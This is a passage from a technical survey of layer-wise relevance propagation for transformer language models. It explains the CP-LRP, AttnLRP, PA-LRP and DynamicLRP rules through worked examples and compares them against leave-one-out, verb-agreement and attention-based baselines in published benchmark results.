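Gradient×Input assigns relevances of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two values, which already add up to the output of 1.4. But the query and the keys also affect the output, so they receive relevance too. The derivative of the output with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i (v_i - o)$, which is −0.32 for the first token and 0.32 for the second. The first derivative is negative because the first token's value is below the average, so extra attention to it lowers the output. Multiplying by the query and the keys gives −0.44 for the query, −0.44 for the first key and 0 for the second. The total relevance is 1.4 − 0.89 = 0.51.

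Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the size of this error in general. The relevance of all the inputs to a head adds up to

$$\sum_j R(o_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_j, v)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_j}$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between logits and values, with each token weighted by its attention weight. In the example the covariance is −0.44. The factor 2 appears because each logit is itself a product, and Gradient×Input gives the full amount to both the query and the key. The error disappears only if the tokens that attract attention have neither higher nor lower values than the rest, which is unlikely because both depend on the same token vectors.

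Normalisation causes a larger loss. It divides a vector by a measure of its size so that the numbers stay in a stable range:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

This formula is for RMSNorm, where $N$ is the number of coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the model, separate from the stabiliser in LRP. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so its $g$ is their standard deviation.

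Doubling every coordinate of $x$ also doubles $g(x)$ and leaves the output unchanged. The sum of Gradient×Input over all coordinates measures how fast the score changes when they all grow in proportion, so this sum must be almost zero. Ali and colleagues give the exact relation for LayerNorm:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the total remains.

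The individual relevances are nonzero but sum to zero. For the vector (7, 1), $g$ is 5 and RMSNorm outputs (1.4, 0.2). If the next layer multiplies these by 1 and 3, the score is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2. Gradient×Input assigns the two inputs relevances of −0.56 and 0.56. The first input therefore appears to lower the score, although it contributed 1.4 of the 2.

### CP-LRP: treating weights and scale as constants

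Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights $p_{ji}$ and the factor $1/g(x)$ as constants during the backward pass. Their method usually goes by the name CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Once the weights are constants, the head is an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies to it:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ji}\, v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{ji'}\, v_{i'}} R(o_j)$$

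The rule divides relevance separately for each coordinate. In the example, the values receive 0.8 and 0.6, and the query and keys receive none. This is the signal-takes-all rule from LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate.

Normalising the vector (7, 1) with a constant $g$ of 5 gives relevances of 7 × 1/5 = 1.4 and 1 × 3/5 = 0.6, which add up to the score of 2. The basic rule also covers LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, because that step is linear.

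Both rules ignore some of the ways an input affects the score. In a question such as "Who wrote the book?", the word "who" may direct a head's attention to a name without supplying any of the value that the head then copies. CP-LRP would give "who" no relevance through that head's query, though it could still receive some by other routes. Similarly, the normalisation rule ignores that a large coordinate shrinks all the others. If the first coordinate of (7, 1) were 0, the output for the second would rise from 0.2 to 1.41 and the score from 2 to 4.24, even though the first coordinate has a relevance of 1.4. Real token vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a single one usually changes $g$ much less.

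Ali and colleagues tested the two rules on transformers for film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), tweets and dialogue. They replaced every token with a placeholder, then restored the original tokens from most to least relevant. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. Generic Attention Explainability is a competing method that combines attention weights with gradients.

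| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotions in tweets | Hate in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

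Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule, as expected from the near-total loss in that layer. On IMDB, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than Gradient×Input, but it contributed more in a second test, which removed the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance and measured the squared change in the model's output. On SST-2, this error was 2.10 for Gradient×Input, 1.78 with the normalisation rule and 1.56 with both rules.

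The sum of the relevances also followed the output score much more closely than with Gradient×Input. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to bias terms.

Ali and colleagues then used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify film reviews, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative scores. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the prediction most towards "positive" included "lee", "barry" and "coen", and those that pushed it towards "negative" included "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro". Replacing these names in the same sentences would have been a useful check, but they wanted to avoid such artificial inputs.

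Implementations of CP-LRP treat the feed-forward network differently, so they can give different results. Ali and colleagues used plain gradients everywhere except in attention and normalisation, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early code therefore had no LRP rule for the activation functions. For example, GELU, a common activation function, outputs −0.16 for an input of −1. If the next weight is 1, the LRP rule passes down −0.16, while Gradient×Input gives 0.08, which has the wrong sign.

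### AttnLRP: giving the attention weights a share

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP cannot explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The attention weights receive

$$R(p_{ji}) = \sum_c \frac{p_{ji}\, v_{i,c}}{2\, o_{j,c} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{j,c})$$

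where $c$ runs over the coordinates of the value. The formula for the values is the same, except that the sum runs over the tokens $j$. The rule first divides the output among the products $p_{ji} v_{i,c}$, as for any sum, and then splits each product equally.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs. If absent factors are set to zero, a product stays zero until the last factor is added. Each factor is last equally often, so each receives the same share. This argument assumes that zero is a sensible value for an absent factor, but a softmax weight is never exactly zero. The same is true of an LSTM's sigmoid gate, and this was an argument against giving the gate relevance.

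In the example, the values receive 0.4 and 0.3, half of what CP-LRP gives them. The attention weights also receive 0.4 and 0.3, and their total of 0.7 continues backwards to the softmax.

For the softmax, AttnLRP replaces the function with its straight-line approximation at the current logits. The slope of output $j$ with respect to logit $i$ is $p_j(1 - p_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-p_j p_i$ otherwise. Multiplying each slope by $s_i$ and by $R(p_j)/p_j$, then adding over $j$, gives

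$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j) \Big)$$

The first logit receives 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7) = −0.22 and the second receives 0. Each logit is the product of the query and a key, so the first logit's relevance is again split equally, with −0.11 going to the query and −0.11 to the first key.

| Method | Values | Query | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.44 | −0.44, 0 | 0.51 |
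| CP-LRP | 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.4 |
| AttnLRP | 0.4, 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.11, 0 | 0.48 |

With AttnLRP, the inputs receive only 0.48 of the original 1.4, even less than with Gradient×Input. The other 0.92 goes to a hidden bias in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this bias is real, because a softmax over $N$ logits of zero still outputs $1/N$ for each of them. They count its relevance as preserved, as they would for an ordinary bias. Even so, the token scores don't add up to the full output score.

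Passing all the relevance through the softmax unchanged causes worse problems. Suppose the second logit, which is 0, were the sum of contributions 2 and −2. It would receive a relevance of 0.3, which the next step would divide by zero plus the stabiliser $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the contributions would receive 600,000 and −600,000. AttnLRP avoids this because its formula multiplies by the logit $s_i$, so a logit of zero gets no relevance.

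Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this with the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 2-7B. They asked it about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and explained one digit of its answer. Two older treatments of the softmax produced relevances with magnitudes of up to about $10^{15}$ and heatmaps that looked like noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to the correct digit in the article, while CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the start-of-text marker.

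AttnLRP uses the same normalisation rule as Ali and colleagues, but derives it from a linear approximation around zero instead of assuming that $g$ is constant.

### How AttnLRP performed on text

In their main tests, Achtibat and colleagues used LLaMA 2-7B to classify IMDB reviews and predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They replaced tokens with zero vectors in 4,000 samples per dataset and, as in the MambaLRP tests, scored each method by the area between the curves for the two removal orders.

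| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AtMan suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers and records the effect. Attention rollout with gradients scales each layer's attention weights by their gradients, then multiplies the results across successive layers. AttnLRP leads every other method by much more than the reported standard errors of 0.04 to 0.15, but its developers ran all the tests.

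AttnLRP scored higher than CP-LRP although it keeps less of the total in the worked example. This agrees with the result for Mamba's output gate, where a rule that did not conserve relevance beat one that did. AttnLRP's higher score suggests that the share given to queries and keys carries useful information, but it does not show that one half is the best share, because the comparison includes no other fraction. The halving repeats at every attention layer, so relevance that passes through the values of five layers keeps only 1/32 of the weight it has under CP-LRP, while relevance that follows the skip connections loses nothing.

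A second test used SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages with the correct answer marked in the text. Achtibat and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly. They counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer and measured the overlap between the tokens with positive relevance and the answer (1 means a perfect match). The table gives the first measure, with the overlap in brackets.

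| Method | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| AtMan | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

CP-LRP nearly matches AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, but falls far behind it on Mixtral. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network with its own softmax sets the weight of each of several feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to these additional non-linear parts. On Mixtral, AtMan beats AttnLRP on one measure, overlap.

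The marked answer is also an imperfect standard. A model has to use the question and the surrounding sentences to find the answer, so a faithful explanation may well highlight words outside the answer. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as indicating a trend.

LRP also assigns relevance to every internal neuron on the way back to the input. With the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responded to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one connected with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron for dryness produced "desert". These interventions show that the neurons can influence the output. They are weaker evidence of how much the original prediction depended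 on the neuron with the highest relevance, because strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes certain words tends to produce those words anyway.

### Relevance for word order

Without extra information, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of tokens, so transformers include a position encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier rules ignore this part of the input. Their method, PA-LRP, uses AttnLRP for the tokens and also collects relevance for position, either once per token at the input or once per token in every layer. The rule depends on the type of encoding.

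**Learned and sinusoidal encodings.** The model adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token embedding $E_i$ before the first block. A learned encoding takes $P_i$ from a trained table, and a sinusoidal one computes it from sines and cosines. In both cases, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$, coordinate by coordinate:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i)$$

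If the embedding contributes 0.6 to a coordinate and the position contributes 0.2, the embedding receives 0.6 of the coordinate's 0.8 relevance and the position receives 0.2.

Bakish and colleagues show that relevance is not conserved if one keeps only the token embedding's share. One can also stop the backward pass at the sum of the token and positional embeddings, $z_i$, as Ali and colleagues did in their conservation test. The token's score then already includes the relevance of its position. Splitting this score into two shares and adding them again would give the same score, so the rule's benefit here is that it shows the shares separately.

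**Rotary encoding.** LLaMA and many other language models rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position:

$$\tilde{q}_i = \mathrm{Rot}_i\, q_i, \qquad \tilde{k}_i = \mathrm{Rot}_i\, k_i$$

The product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. The usual rules treat the rotation as a fixed weight, so all the relevance continues to the query and the key. PA-LRP treats the rotation as a second factor and gives it half:

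$$R(\mathrm{Rot}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{k}_i)$$

In the earlier example, the query and keys together received −0.22, so position would receive −0.11 of it.

**ALiBi.** This encoding adds a term proportional to the distance between two tokens directly to their logit. PA-LRP uses the epsilon rule to separate the distance term from the rest of the logit, and then treats the distance $i - j$ as a sum of $i$ and $-j$. The last step is doubtful. For positions 100 and 99, the distance is 1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for one token and −99 for the other. For positions 2 and 1, it becomes 2 and −1, although the model uses the same distance in both cases. (The formula in the paper also omits the minus sign on the second share, without which the shares do not add up.)

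Bakish and colleagues construct a small attention layer with ALiBi to show what the usual rules lose. Its weights for queries, keys and values are all zero, so attention depends only on distance and the values come entirely from a bias. The usual rules give every token a relevance of zero, which Bakish and colleagues regard as unfaithful. Zero is a defensible score for the tokens, because their content has no effect in this layer. However, the explanation does not show that position mattered.

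PA-LRP computes a token's final score by summing only the positive parts of its relevance over all coordinates and layers. The final scores therefore don't conserve relevance and can't show evidence against a prediction.

The text experiments used LLaMA models, so they tested only the rotary rule. Bakish and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-7B and TinyLLaMA to classify IMDB reviews and used LLaMA 3-8B without further training. The table gives results for adding tokens from most to least relevant. A larger area under the activation curve and a smaller squared error are better.

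| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | Area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| TinyLLaMA, IMDB | Area | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | Error | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | Area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | Area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
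| | Error | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

The improvements are mostly small. Bakish and colleagues report that their method, PA-LRP, lowers the error for TinyLLaMA by 51.41%, but that figure is for the position-only version, and the full method lowers it by about 39%. They also claim better results than AttnLRP on every measure, but in the test that removes tokens, TinyLLaMA's error was slightly higher with PA-LRP (4.082) than with AttnLRP (4.030).

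Position alone does surprisingly well, about as well as AttnLRP, and the equal split offers a partial explanation. Before the negative parts are dropped, a token's rotation receives as much relevance as its query and key content together. A high "position" score therefore shows that the token's queries and keys mattered, but it would be just as high if only their content had made the difference.

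Part of the gain may also come from how PA-LRP adds up the scores. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive sums for each layer, the area for LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. This version did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Applying the same positive sums to AttnLRP without a position rule would show how much the position rule adds.

### Running the rules as a modified backward pass

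CP-LRP needs no special software. As with MambaLRP, a programmer marks certain values in the code as constants, usually with `detach`, and then runs Gradient×Input. In CP-LRP, these values are the attention weights and the normalisation factor.

AttnLRP works almost the same way. If the stabiliser is negligible, halving the relevance at a product is the same as halving the gradient there. In the worked head, the gradients for the values are 0.8 and 0.2. Half of these, multiplied by the values 1 and 3, gives 0.4 and 0.3, as before. The softmax needs no change, because its LRP rule already uses the true slope. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, writes the method in this form:

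$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$$

The tilde marks a gradient with modified local derivatives, and $\odot$ denotes element-wise multiplication. LXT, the AttnLRP developers' library, also includes a slower version that applies the rules explicitly.

LRP's main practical advantage over perturbation methods is speed, and this advantage grows with the length of the text. The longest SQuAD v2 inputs tested by Achtibat and colleagues had 4,060 tokens. Leave-one-out scores for an input of that length would need 4,060 runs of the model, while LRP would need only one forward and one backward pass.

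The disadvantage of LRP is its memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer. Checkpointing stores only some of these results and recomputes the rest, which requires a second forward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Perturbation methods do not need to store these results. They also show how a removal affects every possible output at once, while LRP needs a separate backward pass for each output that a user wants to explain separately.

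Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence for CP-LRP, 0.017 for Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself. CP-LRP is faster than Gradient×Input because it treats some terms as constants, which shortens the gradient computation.

### DynamicLRP and the computation graph

Most LRP software attaches its rules to modules, the building blocks of a model's code. New architectures keep introducing modules that need their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that LXT supports only a few model families, such as LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and BERT, and needs a modified copy of the code for each.

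DynamicLRP instead attaches rules to the elementary operations inside the modules, such as addition and matrix multiplication. When a model runs, the deep learning library records these operations in a computation graph so that it can calculate gradients later. DynamicLRP goes through the same graph from output to input and processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from everything that used its result. Its rules cover 47 operations and can be combined for any model built from those operations.

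The graph stores only the values that gradients require. For an addition $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so the library does not keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and postpones the relevance calculations while it continues down the graph to a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. Suppose $a$ is twice the output of a ReLU, and the library has stored that output as 3. The program doubles it to recover $a = 6$, divides the relevance at the addition and then applies the postponed calculations to each share.

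Lee and Millan Arias illustrate this with an addition rule that uses absolute values:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c$$

The rule avoids division by numbers close to zero and conserves relevance, but it loses the signs of the contributions, a flaw that Bach and colleagues had shown for splits by absolute size. Every skip connection is an addition, so with this rule a branch that lowered the sum would appear to have raised it.

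DynamicLRP had a rule for 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 architectures, including Mamba and the speech recognition model Whisper. This figure measures how widely the program applies, not whether its scores are faithful. On SQuAD v2, the token with the highest relevance score was in the answer for 93.70% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large. Achtibat and colleagues report a similar 94% for AttnLRP, but they used the larger Flan-T5-XL, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods.

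## How well the scores match transformer behaviour

CP-LRP and AttnLRP each beat the alternatives in the paper that introduced it. In later comparisons, results differ on which of the two is better. The ranking depends on the model and on what the test uses as the correct answer, such as the effect of removing a word or the position of a verb's subject.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

When a model is a plain weighted sum, LRP gives each input exactly its leave-one-out score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this agreement remains in the 12-layer BERT-base. The researchers used one model trained on the short sentences of SST and one trained on full IMDB reviews. To get the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time, so that no other token could attend to it, and recorded the change in the class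 score. They correlated these changes with the scores from each explanation method.

They also ran the deletion test in both orders. The table gives the gap between the two curves, where larger is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
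| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but on IMDB the two methods agreed with it almost equally well. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more strongly correlated.

You et al. tested which layers mattered by starting with AttnLRP and switching some layers to CP-LRP's treatment of attention. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. The tenth layer had the largest effect of any single layer (0.32). They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and late layers.

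The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well. Switching the last six layers barely changed the correlation (0.26), and switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The highest value, 0.30, came from switching the first seven, eight or nine layers.

### The rules that You and colleagues blame

The first suspect is AttnLRP's equal split of products. Take the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. A program can compute it as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ or as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, and the equal split gives different answers:

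| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same, so the explanation depends on an arbitrary detail of the program. This violates implementation invariance. Leave-one-out satisfies this principle and gives each input a score of 24 in both cases.

You et al. tested the effect on images of handwritten digits, using an attention layer without a softmax. Two versions of the network multiplied the same matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance alone doesn't produce agreement with leave-one-out.

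In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so a programmer cannot reorder them. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the rule but not how much that flaw matters in BERT. You et al. propose treating larger parts of the attention layer as a single operation, which would remove some of the arbitrariness. In the example, a rule for products of three factors could give each input a score of 8.

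The second suspected cause is the softmax rule. When all the logits are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and LRP may assign relevance to inputs for this even though no input caused it. The rule also relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only for small changes, and removing a token can be a large change.

The evidence against the softmax rule is indirect. Unlike AttnLRP, CP-LRP skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The layer experiments changed both at once, so the higher correlation on SST could come from either change.

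### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

The result of leave-one-out depends on how a token is removed. The attention head in the previous section had two tokens with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 1 and 3, for an output of 1.4. The table shows how much the output falls when each token is removed in three ways, with the query unchanged.

| Way of removing the token | First token | Second token |
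|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero and keep the attention weights | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Set its key and value to zero | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mask it | −1.6 | 0.4 |

Masking the first token moves all the attention to the second, and the output rises to 3. The first token's leave-one-out score is therefore negative, even though the token supplied 0.8 of the original output. CP-LRP matches the first row exactly because it also keeps the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP gives the two tokens scores of about 0.29 and 0.30, counting their keys and values, which match none of the rows.

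Leave-one-out gives redundant words a score of zero, which also distorts its ranking. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" can each raise a review's score by 5, but together add no more than one does alone, and "nice" adds 1. The review scores 6, and the leave-one-out scores for the three words are 0, 0 and 1. Deleting the words in leave-one-out order, starting with "nice", reduces the review's score to 5, 5 and then 0. A method that gave the words 2.5, 2.5 and 1 would delete "superb" and "excellent" first, leaving 6, 1 and then 0. This ranking disagrees with leave-one-out but is quicker to find the words that support the prediction.

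The deletion gaps fit this explanation. On the short SST sentences, the leave-one-out ranking did about as well as both LRP variants. On IMDB, where the verdict appears many times in long reviews, its gap was less than half of theirs. Part of the difference may arise because the IMDB test deleted blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens. But this reflects the same limitation, since the effect of removing one word does not predict the effect of removing many.

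Masked texts are also unusual inputs for BERT, since masked positions normally occur only in the padding after a text. You et al. acknowledge that this may distort their leave-one-out scores. The deletion test has the same weakness, so it isn't a fully independent check.

Leave-one-out is thus the right standard for the narrow question of what the model would do if one word were missing. A low correlation shows that LRP is a poor substitute for that experiment, but not that LRP misrepresents how the model combined the words that were present.

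### Finding the subject of a verb

The verb agreement test that Poerner and colleagues used on LSTMs does not require removing anything. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* applies a similar test to transformers, using 29,000 samples of natural English in which an automatic parser identified the subject of each verb. The explanation methods are applied to the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb.

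The study includes ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the output score. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, but it does not trace the feed-forward networks' contributions back to the input tokens. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens when the model chose the correct form.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
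|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on both GPT-2 models CP-LRP beat it and ALTI-Logit beat both. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changed, since the models are built from similar parts. Two of the researchers had helped develop AttnLRP, which makes its losses on GPT-2 more credible than its wins.

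The subject can rank well without receiving most of the relevance. Its share of all positive relevance was never above 41%, and it was 39% for AttnLRP on the smaller Llama model. The researchers also tested whether the subject had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance. Every LRP result on this test was below the 50% that random scores achieved. They concluded that the measure was unsuitable because other words can legitimately support the correct verb form.

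The parser makes some mistakes, and a model could use a clue other than the subject. Errors in the expected answers can change the scores substantially. An earlier benchmark always chose the first subject in the sentence as the expected answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 on the corrected data.

### Simpler scores from attention

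Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, compared AttnLRP with a method called MACS that uses only attention weights. For each input token $i$ and layer $l$, MACS finds the largest attention weight $m_{l,i}$ that any head gives the token from the current position in the text. It then multiplies across the layers:

$$C_i = \prod_l \left(\alpha\, m_{l,i} + 1 - \alpha\right)$$

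With $\alpha = 0.8$, no layer can reduce a token's score by more than a factor of five. A token scores highly if at least one head attends to it strongly in most layers. (Before this step, MACS also spreads the attention given to earlier output tokens evenly over the input, but leaving this out made almost no difference.)

The tests used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, each with the answer in the accompanying passage. The first measure in the table is how well a method ranks the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. The second compares how the wording of the model's response changes after masking the least relevant tokens and after masking the most relevant ones. Higher is better for both.

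| Method | Finding the answer | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 ± 0.01 | −0.006 ± 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 ± 0.02 | 0.082 ± 0.02 |
| AtMan | 0.315 ± 0.03 | 0.055 ± 0.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 ± 0.03 | 0.323 ± 0.02 |
| MACS | 0.601 ± 0.03 | 0.315 ± 0.02 |

AttnLRP and MACS are close on both measures. In a separate test on news summaries, MACS increased peak memory by 11% and reduced generation speed by 23%, compared with 33% and 53% for AttnLRP.

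The first measure favours MACS, AttnLRP and attention rollout. These methods produce new scores for each token the model generates, and Lan and colleagues kept only the step at which each method located the answer best. AtMan produces a single set of scores for the whole response, so it could not benefit from this choice. A user who doesn't know the answer could not tell which step to choose. For MACS, the best step came before the model began to write the answer in 97.68% of cases, which Lan and colleagues interpret as the model looking up the answer in advance.

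MACS ignores the values that attention carries, so it cannot distinguish tokens that raised the output score from tokens that lowered it. Its success suggests that finding an answer in a passage is a fairly easy test, because the model has to attend to the words it copies. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. It combines the scores from two tests on Llama 3.1-8B, one that removed the most relevant tokens and one that kept only those. On SQuAD, the average attention from the last token scored 72.40, almost as high as the paper's own method (74.78). On IMDB, where the evidence is spread over a whole review, attention scored 11.53 and the paper's method scored 30.17.

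Their method also makes a single backward pass and uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, but it lets the user choose how much weight the queries, keys and values receive. The tests on input tokens included no version of LRP, so they do not show whether adjusting the weights improves on AttnLRP's fixed half-and-half split.

### Tests on internal components

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares AttnLRP with other methods for finding the parts of a model, such as attention heads, that a task depends on. It uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the highest-scoring parts active and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different input. With a good ranking, the model keeps its original preference even when few parts are active.

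Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by training. At each step it picks a random number of parts to keep, replaces the others and adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. It beat every baseline that Arora and colleagues tested, including AttnLRP, by statistically significant margins.

This is evidence that AttnLRP is not the best method for finding which heads a task needs. It is weak evidence about explanations of individual texts, because the trained method produces one ranking for a whole task. The trained method also optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while AttnLRP is not trained.

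### Which score to explain in generated text

Unlike a classifier, which produces one set of class scores, a language model produces new scores for every token it writes. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an explanation is ambiguous unless it specifies the score, what is held fixed, the output to explain, the generation process and the tokens that can receive relevance.

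Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help it predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which adjective. If earlier output tokens can receive relevance, they may get most of the relevance for "noir". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from this that the prompt did not matter.

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's earlier output received 29% of the total absolute attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Another 36% went to formatting tokens, mainly the beginning-of-text marker. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and explained only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at just 0.63 with the original ranking.

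These experiments used integrated gradients. In that method, holding the earlier output fixed changes the path from the baseline to the real input, and therefore the scores of the prompt tokens. LRP has no such path, so a single backward pass gives the prompt tokens the same scores whether or not the explanation shows the scores of the earlier output.

However, hiding those scores doesn't trace them back to the prompt. If "noir" has a relevance of 10 and "Le chien est" receives 6 of it, the backward pass assigns that 6 to the embeddings of those three words and ends there. The model chose the three words in earlier steps because of the prompt. Explaining those choices would require further backward passes from the scores of "Le", "chien" and "est".

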